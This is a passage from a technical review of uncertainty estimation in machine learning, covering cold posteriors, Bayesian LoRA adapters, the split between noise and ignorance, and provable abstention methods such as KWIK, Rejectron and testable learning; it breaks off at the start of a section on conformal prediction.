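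*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* attributed the effect to *data augmentation*, which means training on flipped and cropped copies of each image. Augmentation gives the network more data than Bayes' rule accounts for, and a temperature below 1 may partly correct for this. When the researchers switched augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' own code, the effect disappeared. This cannot be the full explanation for the film reviews, because the original experiment on them did not use augmentation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on the same kind of network and found the best accuracy at T = 1. However, the two teams used different sampling methods and different prior variances (1 in the first study and 1/40 in the second), and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

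Later work suggests the effect has several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it with each of the three factors in its title on its own. Curation means keeping only images whose labels are clear, so each label is stronger evidence than the model assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more general account, proving that cold posteriors help only if the Bayesian posterior *underfits*, meaning it fits the data less closely than it should.

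On this account, lowering the temperature T is a legitimate way to correct underfitting. But a developer has to choose T by testing it on available data, and the chosen value may not suit other data. In the experiments on distorted digits, setting T to 0.01 improved results for some kinds of noise, worsened them for brightened and striped images, and did not significantly improve them on average.

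### Where uncertainty away from the data comes from

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, question the expectation that a Bayesian network will be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a learner that considers only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere. A few examples are enough to rule out h. The learner has applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet it is now certain of g on every input, however far from those examples. Whether a Bayesian learner stays uncertain on unfamiliar inputs depends on which functions its prior allowed.

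Some priors behave as people hope, with uncertainty that starts high everywhere and falls only near data. A *Gaussian process* is a prior defined directly on functions, through a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With the RBF kernel, a common choice, this formula is k = e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs in suitable units. The variance starts at 1 everywhere. After one exact observation, it becomes 1 − k² at distance d from the observed point, which is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and over 0.999 at distance 3.

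A neural network's prior over functions comes indirectly from its architecture and the prior on its weights. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can design an informative prior for a single weight, because nobody can interpret what it does. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, researchers can calculate the resulting prior over functions exactly, and D'Angelo and Henning found that its uncertainty did not follow the data as the RBF kernel's does. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with HMC on small problems, behaved much like the infinite ones, so the failure does not come from poor approximation.

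One test used infinitely wide networks trained to tell two digits apart, and compared the most uncertain familiar digit with the least uncertain picture of clothing. The networks were much more uncertain about the digit. Because these are the two most extreme cases, they show that uncertainty can rank familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order, but not how often it does. The HMC results on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.881, suggest that the ranking is right more often than not.

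Developers cannot tell from good performance on test data whether a prior is suitable for inputs unlike that data. On film reviews, three different weight priors gave nearly the same accuracy (86.3%, 86.6% and 86.9%). D'Angelo and Henning show that two priors can fit the same training data well and still give very different uncertainties away from it. Researchers have developed ways to choose weight priors that match a desired prior over functions, but these methods need a list of inputs on which the match should hold, so developers would have to anticipate the unfamiliar inputs, as they do with outlier exposure.

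A prior that helps a network learn may remove uncertainty that would help it detect novelty. D'Angelo and Henning generated data from a repeating pattern. A prior that allowed only repeating functions gave an average squared error of 0.014 on new data, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, but it also stayed confident far from the training data. That confidence is a defect in a novelty detector, but for someone who wants to know where the predictor will be right, it is a defect only if the pattern stops repeating, and we cannot tell from the training data whether it does.

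### When every candidate model is wrong

Bayes' rule divides probability among the models under consideration, assuming that one of them is right. If none is, the set of models is *misspecified*, and the posterior can put very high probability on a wrong answer.

Suppose the true relation is y = x², and a Bayesian learner that can fit only straight lines is given 10,000 measurements, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and noise of known standard deviation 0.1. The posterior concentrates near the line y = x − 1/6. At x = 3, the learner predicts an average outcome of 2.83, give or take 0.02, but the right answer is 9. A hundred times as much data would make the margin ten times narrower but barely move the line.

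Neural networks can fit curves, so they are less exposed to this error within the range of their training data. They can still be misspecified in other ways. For example, a classifier has the same list of classes whatever its weights are, so the posterior cannot give any probability to a class missing from that list. D'Angelo and Henning note that a posterior over weights leaves out uncertainty about whether the model is right, and their own analysis assumes that it is.

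Here the posterior becomes too narrow around a wrong model, whereas in the black pixel example it stayed too wide for a weight that should have been zero. Statisticians who worry about misspecification often use temperatures above 1 to slow this narrowing, but the deep learning experiments favoured temperatures below 1. A developer who does not know which problem is present therefore cannot tell whether to raise or lower the temperature.

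### Bayesian adapters for language models

In *Position*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue that deep learning research focuses too much on accuracy on large image and language datasets, and that Bayesian methods could help with neglected matters such as uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data. The 25 authors include Kristiadi, Hennig, and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of both HMC studies. The paper calls for more research and acknowledges that obstacles remain. The most obvious is size, since HMC is far from able to sample a posterior over all the weights of a large language model.

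Most current work therefore treats only a small added part of the model as uncertain. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a language model with little compute, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes the Bayesian version, which puts a posterior on A, B or both and averages the model's predictions over N samples from it.

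Researchers have applied the older approximations to adapters. *BaRA* (2026) lists a Laplace approximation, BLoB, which learns means and covariances during fine-tuning, and ScalaBL, which uses variational inference in a smaller space. It says such methods substantially improve uncertainty estimates. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both adapter matrices, A and B, random and warns that a plain Gaussian may be too restrictive for language models. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) saves more computation by treating an adapter of rank r as a sum of r simple components and modeling uncertainty only about which of them should be active. The paper reports strong results with minimal overhead.

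Averaging over ten sampled adapters takes about ten runs of the model for each answer. *BaLoRA* (2026) adds random noise to the adapter matrix A during fine-tuning, in an amount that depends on the input. Developers can then merge the average adapter into the original weights, so that predictions take no more compute than usual. The merged model may benefit from this training, but because it is a single model, users cannot measure disagreement between samples.

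Even with many samples, the posterior describes uncertainty only about the adapter, with the original weights held fixed. If a language model learned during pretraining that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the fine-tuning data never mention Australia, every sample starts from the same mistake. The samples might disagree about the capital, but only because the prior on the adapter happens to change that answer, as it might change a correct one. The partly trained copies in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' study disagreed less the more training they shared, and adapters fitted to one finished model share all of its pretraining.

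## Can uncertainty from ignorance be separated from uncertainty from noise?

Ensembles and Bayesian networks average many predictions into one, and the average alone does not show why the prediction is uncertain. If a classifier gives an X-ray a 50% probability of pneumonia, the image may be so unclear that only half of patients with similar images have the disease, or the classifier may have been trained on too few images like it. The first case is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the outcome and remains even with more data of the same kind. More data can reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, the second case, because it comes from missing knowledge.

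The cause affects what a hospital should do. If the classifier lacks examples, the hospital can collect more of them or pass the case to a radiologist who has seen such images before. If the image itself is unclear, more examples will not help, and doctors need a different test or must act on the 50%. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations for language models. If the model lacks a fact, it should abstain or look it up. If a request has many right answers, such as naming any desert animal, the model can give one of them. If a question leaves out whom or what it is about, the model should ask.

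### The entropy formula

The usual way to separate the two needs several models, such as the members of an ensemble or samples from a posterior. It uses entropy, H, calculated as for semantic entropy but from the probabilities that a model gives the possible answers. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two answers has 1 bit. If M models make predictions p₁, …, p_M with average p̄, then

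H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models is the noise term, because a user who knew which model was right would still face that model's uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the ignorance term. It is the *mutual information* between the answer and the model's parameters, which is how much learning which model is right would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average. It equals the deep-ensemble measure of disagreement described earlier, divided by the number of models.

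Suppose one model gives "cat" a 90% probability and another gives it 10%, with "dog" as the only alternative. The average prediction is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which counts as noise, and the remaining 0.53 bits are ignorance. If both models give "cat" 50%, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is noise. The table shows more cases.

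| Probability the models give "cat" | Total | Noise | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Many models, spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 100% and 80% | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but dispute the names of the terms. They list properties that any measure of ignorance should have, then check whether mutual information has them.

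A measure of ignorance should be highest when the learner knows nothing. Statisticians often represent that state by treating every probability from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The formula then gives only 0.28 bits of ignorance and 0.72 bits of noise, although a learner without any data has no evidence of noise. The ignorance term reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the models give "cat" a probability of 100% and the other half give "dog" a probability of 100%. A learner with those models already knows something, namely that the animal is clearly one or the other.

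The ignorance term should also stay the same when all the models' probabilities shift by the same amount. In the table, 60% and 40% differ by as much as 100% and 80%, yet the term is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.11 for the second. Wimmer and colleagues also claim that the term can violate the rule that it should rise when the models move further apart around the same average. But their example changes the average too. With a fixed average, more spread never lowers the term, because entropy is a concave function.

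They conclude that mutual information measures conflict among models better than it measures ignorance. Conflict is the right thing to measure for some purposes, such as choosing which image to label next. If half the models are certain of "cat" and half of "dog", one label resolves the disagreement, so a developer should pick that image. But a developer who wants to know how little the models have learned needs a different measure.

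Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before any data arrive, total uncertainty and ignorance should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, noise must then be zero, even when the learner is predicting a fair coin toss. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the noise term started high and fell as the networks received more training photographs. The photographs had not become less ambiguous, so the noise term included some ignorance.

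### How closely the two estimates follow each other

If the formula separated noise from ignorance, some images should score high on one term and low on the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the noise and ignorance terms was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means that both terms put the images in the same order.

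Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is inevitable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and networks therefore learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that two scores, the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network's uncertainty, had a correlation of only 0.15. The distance was best at detecting distorted images and was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about a photograph, whereas the network's uncertainty partly tracked that disagreement. This is promising, but the researchers had fitted the distance method to distortions of the same strength as those in the test, and its advantage vanished on stronger ones.

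*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the link between the two terms is arithmetic. Suppose four models are certain of "cat" and a fifth gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%. The total uncertainty is 0.14 bits, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.05 is ignorance. With five models and two classes, no other set of predictions with this total has less noise, so the formula must count at least about two thirds of the uncertainty as noise, whatever its real cause. For the same total, the minimum noise falls to 0.07 bits with ten models and to zero with fifty, because 49 models can then be certain of "cat" and one of "dog".

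This restriction affects only predictions with a noise term below 1/M bits, or 0.2 bits for five models. Large networks make many such confident predictions, which helps explain why measured disagreement can fall sharply as networks grow. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments, the ignorance term made up only about 20% of total uncertainty for the largest networks. The noise term was often better at detecting images from classes left out of training than the ignorance term, which is usually used for this. The proof covers two classes, and the exact boundary for more classes is still a conjecture.

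### Why a loss function does not teach ignorance

Some developers train a single network to output a distribution over probabilities instead of using an ensemble. For a coin, such a network might estimate that the chance of heads is probably between 40% and 80%, with the width of that range representing its ignorance. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows why the usual training does not make the width an accurate measure of ignorance.

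Let Q be the reported distribution over θ, the chance of heads, and let y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A common training loss averages the squared error over Q, which gives

average of (θ − y)² over Q = (mean of Q − y)² + variance of Q.

Any spread in the network's prediction adds to the loss. After ten tosses, a standard deviation of 0.14 would be reasonable, but it adds about 0.02 to the loss on every toss. The loss is lowest when the network puts all its weight on the observed share of heads, so training pushes it towards complete certainty whether it has seen ten tosses or ten million.

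Developers can add a reward for spread, weighted by a constant λ, but then the reported ignorance depends on λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated this with tosses of a fair coin, scoring reported ignorance from 0 (a single value) to about 10 (complete ignorance). After ten tosses, the score was 0 for λ = 0.00001, 7.4 for λ = 0.1 and almost 10 for λ = 10. After 100,000 tosses, the scores were 0, 1.6 and 4.9.

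The data do not determine λ. The middle setting looks sensible because the spread starts wide and shrinks as tosses accumulate. However, it gave nearly the same spread for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 5% of the time, although 100,000 tosses determine the second coin's probability more than twice as precisely. Bengs and colleagues proved that a λ that is too small makes the network show no uncertainty from the start, and that one that is too large prevents it from ever converging on the truth. Their theorems may not cover some values in between.

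Uncertainty from ignorance is hard to separate from uncertainty from noise because training data contain outcomes but no examples of the correct amount of ignorance. Outcomes can show that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but not how unsure a learner should have been after ten tosses, because that also depends on what the learner assumed beforehand. Bayesian methods express those assumptions as a prior, so errors in the prior carry over into their estimates of ignorance.

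### Questions with several right answers

Researchers usually test uncertainty in language models on questions that have one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that this choice explains much of the methods' success. They write p* for the true distribution of answers and p for the model's, and divide the model's expected loss into

H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p),

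where H(p*) is the noise and the KL divergence is the ignorance. With only one right answer, the noise is zero and the ignorance is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. If no answer has more than 50%, the right one cannot have more than 50% either, so the ignorance is at least 1 bit. High entropy is then a sure sign of ignorance. Low entropy is a weaker sign of knowledge, but a model with a low average loss cannot often be confident and wrong.

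Neither inference holds for a question with several right answers, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" A model that gives a third of its probability to each right answer (heat, fuel and oxygen) is close to perfect. If it is asked where Judi Dench was born and splits its probability evenly among Yorkshire, the right answer, and two other counties, it has 1.58 bits of ignorance. The two predictions have the same entropy, and no other score calculated from the probabilities alone can separate them. Ensembles have the same problem. Three models that are each certain of a different component of the fire triangle disagree as much as three models can, yet their average is almost exactly right.

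Tomov and colleagues built test questions whose answer distributions they estimated from how often facts occur together in text, and they report that existing methods fell to near-random performance on them. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, the estimate is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. This standard is strict, because it assigns about 0.56 bits of ignorance to a model that answers "Elsa" 95% of the time, even though most people would accept the model's answer every time.

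Goloburda and colleagues counted any valid answer as correct and found a smaller decline. They wrote 539 questions with one right answer, then made a version of each with several right answers and a version too vague to answer. They scored 16 methods by how well each ranked five language models' responses from reliable to unreliable, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the questions with one right answer and 0.43 on those with several. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.61 and 0.26, respectively. Mixing vague questions with the single-answer ones also lowered every method's score.

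The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they define ignorance differently. Goloburda and colleagues' test is fairer when any valid answer will do. But when a patient asks which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, the valid answers are not interchangeable, and a model needs to have learned more than one of them. Even then, how often a drug appears in text is a poor guide to which drug the patient needs.

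### What the repairs achieve

The simplest repair replaces entropy with variance and treats each class separately, as *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) does. For a class to which the models give an average probability p̄_c,

p̄_c(1 − p̄_c) = average of p_c(1 − p_c) + variance of p_c,

where the average is the noise and the variance is the ignorance. Models that give "cat" 90% and 10% have a total of 0.25, with 0.09 of noise and 0.16 of ignorance. The pairs 60% and 40% and 100% and 80% now both have an ignorance of 0.01, so moving the probabilities together no longer matters. A doctor can also see which disease the models disagree about.

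Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) write in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that this version avoids the violations Wimmer and colleagues found. It avoids the violation involving the shift, but not the one involving complete ignorance. Models spread evenly from 0% to 100% get an ignorance of only 0.08, compared with 0.25 for models split between certainty of "cat" and certainty of "dog".

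Grünefeld and colleagues then estimated the variance for language models without training an ensemble, by measuring how strongly an answer's probability responds to small changes in the weights. Together, the variance and noise estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, where questions have competing plausible answers. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the AUROC was close to chance. This is a serious weakness because missing facts are a central case of ignorance.

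*Credal sets* deal with complete ignorance more directly. A credal set contains every probability that remains plausible, often as an interval. For the probability that a coin lands heads, the interval is 50% to 50% if the coin is known to be fair, and 0% to 100% if nothing is known about it. A single probability of 50% cannot express this difference, and *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that a predictor with one precise distribution has zero epistemic uncertainty by construction.

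*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals to classify text. Five small add-ons to one language model each estimate, for example, whether a restaurant review praises the service. The lowest and highest estimates form the interval, and the variance of the five estimates measures ignorance. A separate component measures noise by learning to predict how much human annotators disagree. On restaurant reviews, one version's noise estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for a deep ensemble. One would expect a large gain like this from a component trained on annotator disagreement. The ignorance estimate had a correlation of only 0.25 with errors, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble. If all five add-ons make the same mistake, the interval is narrow even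 though the estimates are wrong.

Training on pairs of answers supplies some of the information that single outcomes lack. Daniel Johnson and colleagues proposed it in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024). Imagine one bag of fair coins and another in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Single tosses of coins from either bag come up heads 50% of the time. Two tosses of the same coin match half the time for the first bag and always for the second. A model trained to predict both tosses together therefore has to represent the difference, and the variance can be calculated from its predictions:

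variance of θ = P(two heads) − P(heads)².

This difference is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the fair coins and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the others. For a classifier, the two tosses correspond to two independent answers about the same input. If seeing one answer improves the prediction of the other, some of the model's uncertainty came from ignorance of the probabilities. The method answers Bengs and colleagues' objection by changing the data. Its main drawback is that most datasets have only one answer per input, and copying that answer would make noise look like ignorance. The estimate is also reliable only for inputs like those in the training pairs.

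For language models, researchers have tried to measure noise and ignorance separately. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, compared a model's internal activity on ambiguous and unambiguous versions of the same sentences. They then fine-tuned the model along the directions in which the activity differed, which greatly improved calibration and maintained accuracy. *Uncovering Confident Failures* measures ignorance as the disagreement between models of similar size beyond the variation within each model's own answers. This can catch a model that always answers "Sydney" when other models answer "Canberra", but it misses the many errors that language models share.

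### Noise relative to a model and a data source

The choice of formula alone can change the split. For models that give "cat" 90% and 10%, ignorance is 53% of the total by entropy and 64% by variance. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that neither figure is wrong, because each follows from a choice of loss function. They take the loss that the true distribution p* would receive if outcomes came from the models' own predictions. With logarithmic loss, its average over the models is

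KL(p̄ ‖ p*) + ignorance term + noise term.

The last two terms, for ignorance and noise, are the ones in the entropy formula. With squared loss, they are variances instead. The first term is the error of the average prediction, which nobody can calculate without knowing the truth. Suppose an X-ray has a 1% probability of showing pneumonia and every model gives it 99%. The ignorance term is zero and the noise term is 0.08 bits, but the error of the average prediction is 6.5 bits. Alamri and colleagues quote a warning from Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) that uncertainty alone is not a reliable guide to whether a model can be trusted, and that some external check is needed.

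Researchers disagree about whether to keep the two categories. According to Alamri and colleagues, Michael Kirchhof, who co-authored the ImageNet benchmark, and others argued in 2025 for classifying uncertainty differently. Yusuf Sale and colleagues replied in 2026 that the distinction is sound and the problem lies in the current mathematics.

The distinction holds if one specifies which inputs the predictor receives and where more training data would come from. Two patients may have identical X-rays although only one has pneumonia. For a predictor that receives only the image, the uncertainty about which patient is ill is noise, but adding a blood test might remove it. Similarly, a vague question stops being ambiguous once the user explains it. Ignorance depends on the source of data. A million more images from the home hospital may do nothing to reduce a classifier's ignorance about a new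 scanner, while a few hundred from that scanner might be enough.

The split also depends on the set of candidate models. Bengs and colleagues note that a more flexible model has more epistemic uncertainty given the same data. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to classify rectangles as tall or wide, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to squares. The growing uncertainty appeared largely as noise with a deep ensemble, which is the desired result for shapes between the two classes, but most of it appeared as ignorance with a Laplace approximation.

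Once the inputs, the candidate models and the data source are fixed, a developer can check the split between ignorance and noise by collecting more data and seeing whether the errors fall, or by getting several independent labels for each case. Both checks need outcomes from cases like the one in question. A doctor with a single image from an unfamiliar scanner has no such outcomes, so a low estimate of uncertainty from ignorance is not a good reason to act on the classifier's answer.

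## When can a predictor be guaranteed to abstain where it would err?

Uncertainty estimates can fail without warning in a new situation, so theorists have asked when a predictor can be proved to abstain instead of making a mistake. Several such proofs exist, and each needs assumptions about how the new situation relates to the one the predictor was trained on.

### How the cost of an error sets the threshold

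C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a predictor should abstain, assuming that its probabilities are correct. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The predictor should therefore answer only if

p > 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not require exact probabilities, only estimates on the correct side of the threshold, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

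That is still difficult when a wrong answer is much worse than an abstention. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −999 and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it scores p − 999(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 99.9%. A predictor that gives at least 99.9% confidence to answers that are right 99% of the time loses an average of 9 points on each of them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, but developers need data to set those thresholds too.

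A developer can check a claim of 99.9% accuracy by counting errors among the predictor's confident answers. A predictor that is wrong once in a thousand times gets n independent cases right with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. The developer needs about 3,000 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. One error raises the requirement to about 4,740 cases. The cases must also come from the conditions in which people will use the predictor. In a novel situation, no such cases exist yet, so a guarantee that covers the first case has to rest on something other than counting errors.

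### Knowing what follows from past answers

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a framework called KWIK, in which a learner may abstain but may not make mistakes. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules. An opponent picks one of them as the true rule, then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must give an answer within ε of the truth or say "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it sees the right answer, possibly with noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of abstentions must stay within a bound B(ε, δ). Because the opponent can choose any inputs, the guarantee holds however much the inputs change.

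The paper's main example is an agent learning what it costs to travel along different roads. Three numbers describe each road, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The agent has learned that road [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and road [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Subtracting the second road from the first shows that [0, 1, 1] costs 2, whatever the weights are. These two known costs don't determine the cost of [0, 0, 1]. An ordinary regression might guess that all the weights are 1, which fits both known costs, and predict a cost of 1. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, so this road is free, but an agent that trusts the guess may never try it.

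A KWIK learner for linear functions without noise answers only if the new input is a weighted sum of past inputs, meaning it lies in their *span*. Otherwise it abstains and receives the correct answer, and the new input adds a direction to the span. A space with n dimensions has only n independent directions, so the learner abstains at most n times.

For a finite set of rules, the learner can keep every rule that fits the answers so far and respond only when they all agree. Whenever it abstains, the answer it then receives eliminates at least one rule. Suppose a bar has 20 regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. There are 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 379 abstentions to learn which of more than a million possible groups of regulars will fight.

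Noise makes learning slower. The paper's method abstains on about 18,400 tosses before it reports a coin's chance of heads to within one percentage point, with a 5% risk of failure. For linear functions with noise, its bound on abstentions grows roughly as n³/ε⁴.

The number of abstentions is exponential for some sets of rules, such as those that hold only if several yes-or-no conditions are all met. A combination lock with n switches is an extreme case, since only one combination opens it. After any number of failed combinations, the next one might still open the lock, so a KWIK learner, which must never be wrong, has to keep abstaining. A learner that may make mistakes can predict "stays shut" every time and be wrong once. In general, rules of this type take at most n + 1 mistakes to learn, but a KWIK learner may need a number of abstentions that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2).

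Like Bayesian inference, KWIK can fail if the true rule is not among the candidates. For example, a learner that considers only straight lines through the origin stops abstaining after one nonzero input, even if the true relation is a curve.

Li, Littman and Walsh designed KWIK partly for agents that explore. When the cost of a road is unknown, their agent provisionally assumes it is zero, which makes the agent more likely to try the road. This assumption is reasonable if the worst outcome is an expensive journey, but not if one action can do permanent harm.

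### Looking at the new inputs before answering

KWIK fails even for some very simple rules. Suppose a vaccine stays usable within an unknown range of temperatures, and a learner knows that 5 degrees is safe and 10 degrees is not. An opponent can keep choosing temperatures between the highest known safe one and the lowest known unsafe one, and the learner must abstain each time. The gap shrinks but never closes, so the number of abstentions has no limit.

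*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) showed that such rules become learnable if the learner is given an unlabeled batch of the new inputs before it decides where to abstain. The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees on as many of the new inputs as possible. If the two disagree on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the algorithm abstains wherever they differ and searches again among the remaining inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so the search ends within 1/ε rounds.

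When the search stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the batch. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples, so it is among the rules the search considers, though the algorithm does not need to identify it. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with h on those points, and the search would have continued.

The algorithm could achieve this by abstaining on everything, so the theorem also limits how often it abstains on inputs like those in training. The limit depends on the *VC dimension* d of the set of rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1%, the limit is about 42% for a million training examples and a million new inputs, and about 5% for ten million of each.

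Even so, this guarantee is weaker than the high-stakes example requires. The 0.1% is a share of all new inputs, including those on which the algorithm abstains. If it answers only 1% of the new inputs, up to a tenth of its answers could be wrong. The theorem also sets no fixed limit on how often the algorithm can abstain on unfamiliar inputs. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the old ones, it may abstain on all of them.

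Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm on handwriting. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters, then gave it two batches of images. Half of the first batch were capitals, and half of the second were near-identical copies of letters the classifier had already got wrong. The algorithm learned to distinguish each batch from the training data and rejected images that looked clearly new. On both batches, it made few errors and rejected few familiar letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that does not use the batch, performed well on the capitals but failed on the repeated mistakes.

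Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, returned to Chow's fixed costs. They note that abstaining whenever the training data do not settle the answer, as KWIK does, can mean abstaining on every new input even when nothing has changed. Their algorithm instead considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses abstentions that minimise the worst average cost under any of them. If an error costs 1 and an abstention α, the expected cost is at most

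α · D + 2d log₂(3n)/n,

where D is the *total variation distance* between the old and new inputs, which is 0 if their distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap.

In the high-stakes example, α is 0.001. Suppose half of the new inputs are of a kind absent from training, so that D = 0.5. With d = 10 and ten million examples, the bound is 0.00055, or 0.55 on the scale where an error adds a loss of 1,000. Abstaining on everything would give a loss of 1, and abstaining on exactly the unfamiliar half would give 0.5. The algorithm comes close to 0.5 without being told which inputs are unfamiliar.

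These theorems do not contradict the proof that no detector can learn to flag every kind of novelty, because that proof concerns algorithms that see only familiar examples. The guarantees therefore depend on the batch, which may arrive too late. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019. Scans of Covid patients might look normal individually but suspicious as a group. Detecting the group is useful even in hindsight, but it does not help the first patients.

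Both papers also assume that the correct label for each input stays the same, which rules out concept drift, such as a new law that changes which images are illegal. Their algorithms rely on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. For many simple sets of rules, finding that rule is computationally intractable in the worst case, and training a neural network is not guaranteed to find the best one.

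### Testing a whole batch at once

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) asked for a simpler decision that a computer can make in reasonable time. Their learner either accepts the new inputs as a whole and returns a classifier, or rejects them all. With high probability, a classifier it returns has an error rate of at most ε on the new inputs. The learner must also accept with high probability if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones.

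One of their methods compares *moments*, which are averages of products of the input's values. First-degree moments are means, and second-degree moments capture variances and correlations. If all moments up to degree k are close to those of the training distribution, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and classifies inputs by its sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average hardly changes when the moments match. For an input of 100 numbers and k = 4, the test compares about 4.6 million moments.

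The method gives efficient algorithms for several standard types of rule, including small decision trees and *halfspaces*, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. The proofs assume that training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Testing can also be much harder than learning. For convex regions in d dimensions, known algorithms for learning from familiar data take time that grows roughly as 2^√d, but any learner with this guarantee needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^d, up to constants in the exponents.

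If no available rule is perfect on both old and new data, the guaranteed upper bound on error rises to a multiple of λ plus ε, where λ is the smallest total error that any one rule has on the two. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. A user cannot measure λ without labels from the new situation, so the test can fail to detect a change in the correct labels.

### Conformal prediction

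*Conformal prediction* makes no assumption about the form of the true rule and works with any predictor, including a neural network. Instead of abstaining, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. In the common *split* version, a developer sets aside n labelled calibration examples and gives each a score that is higher when the predictor does worse, such as 1 minus the probability of the right label. Let τ be the score in position

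⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

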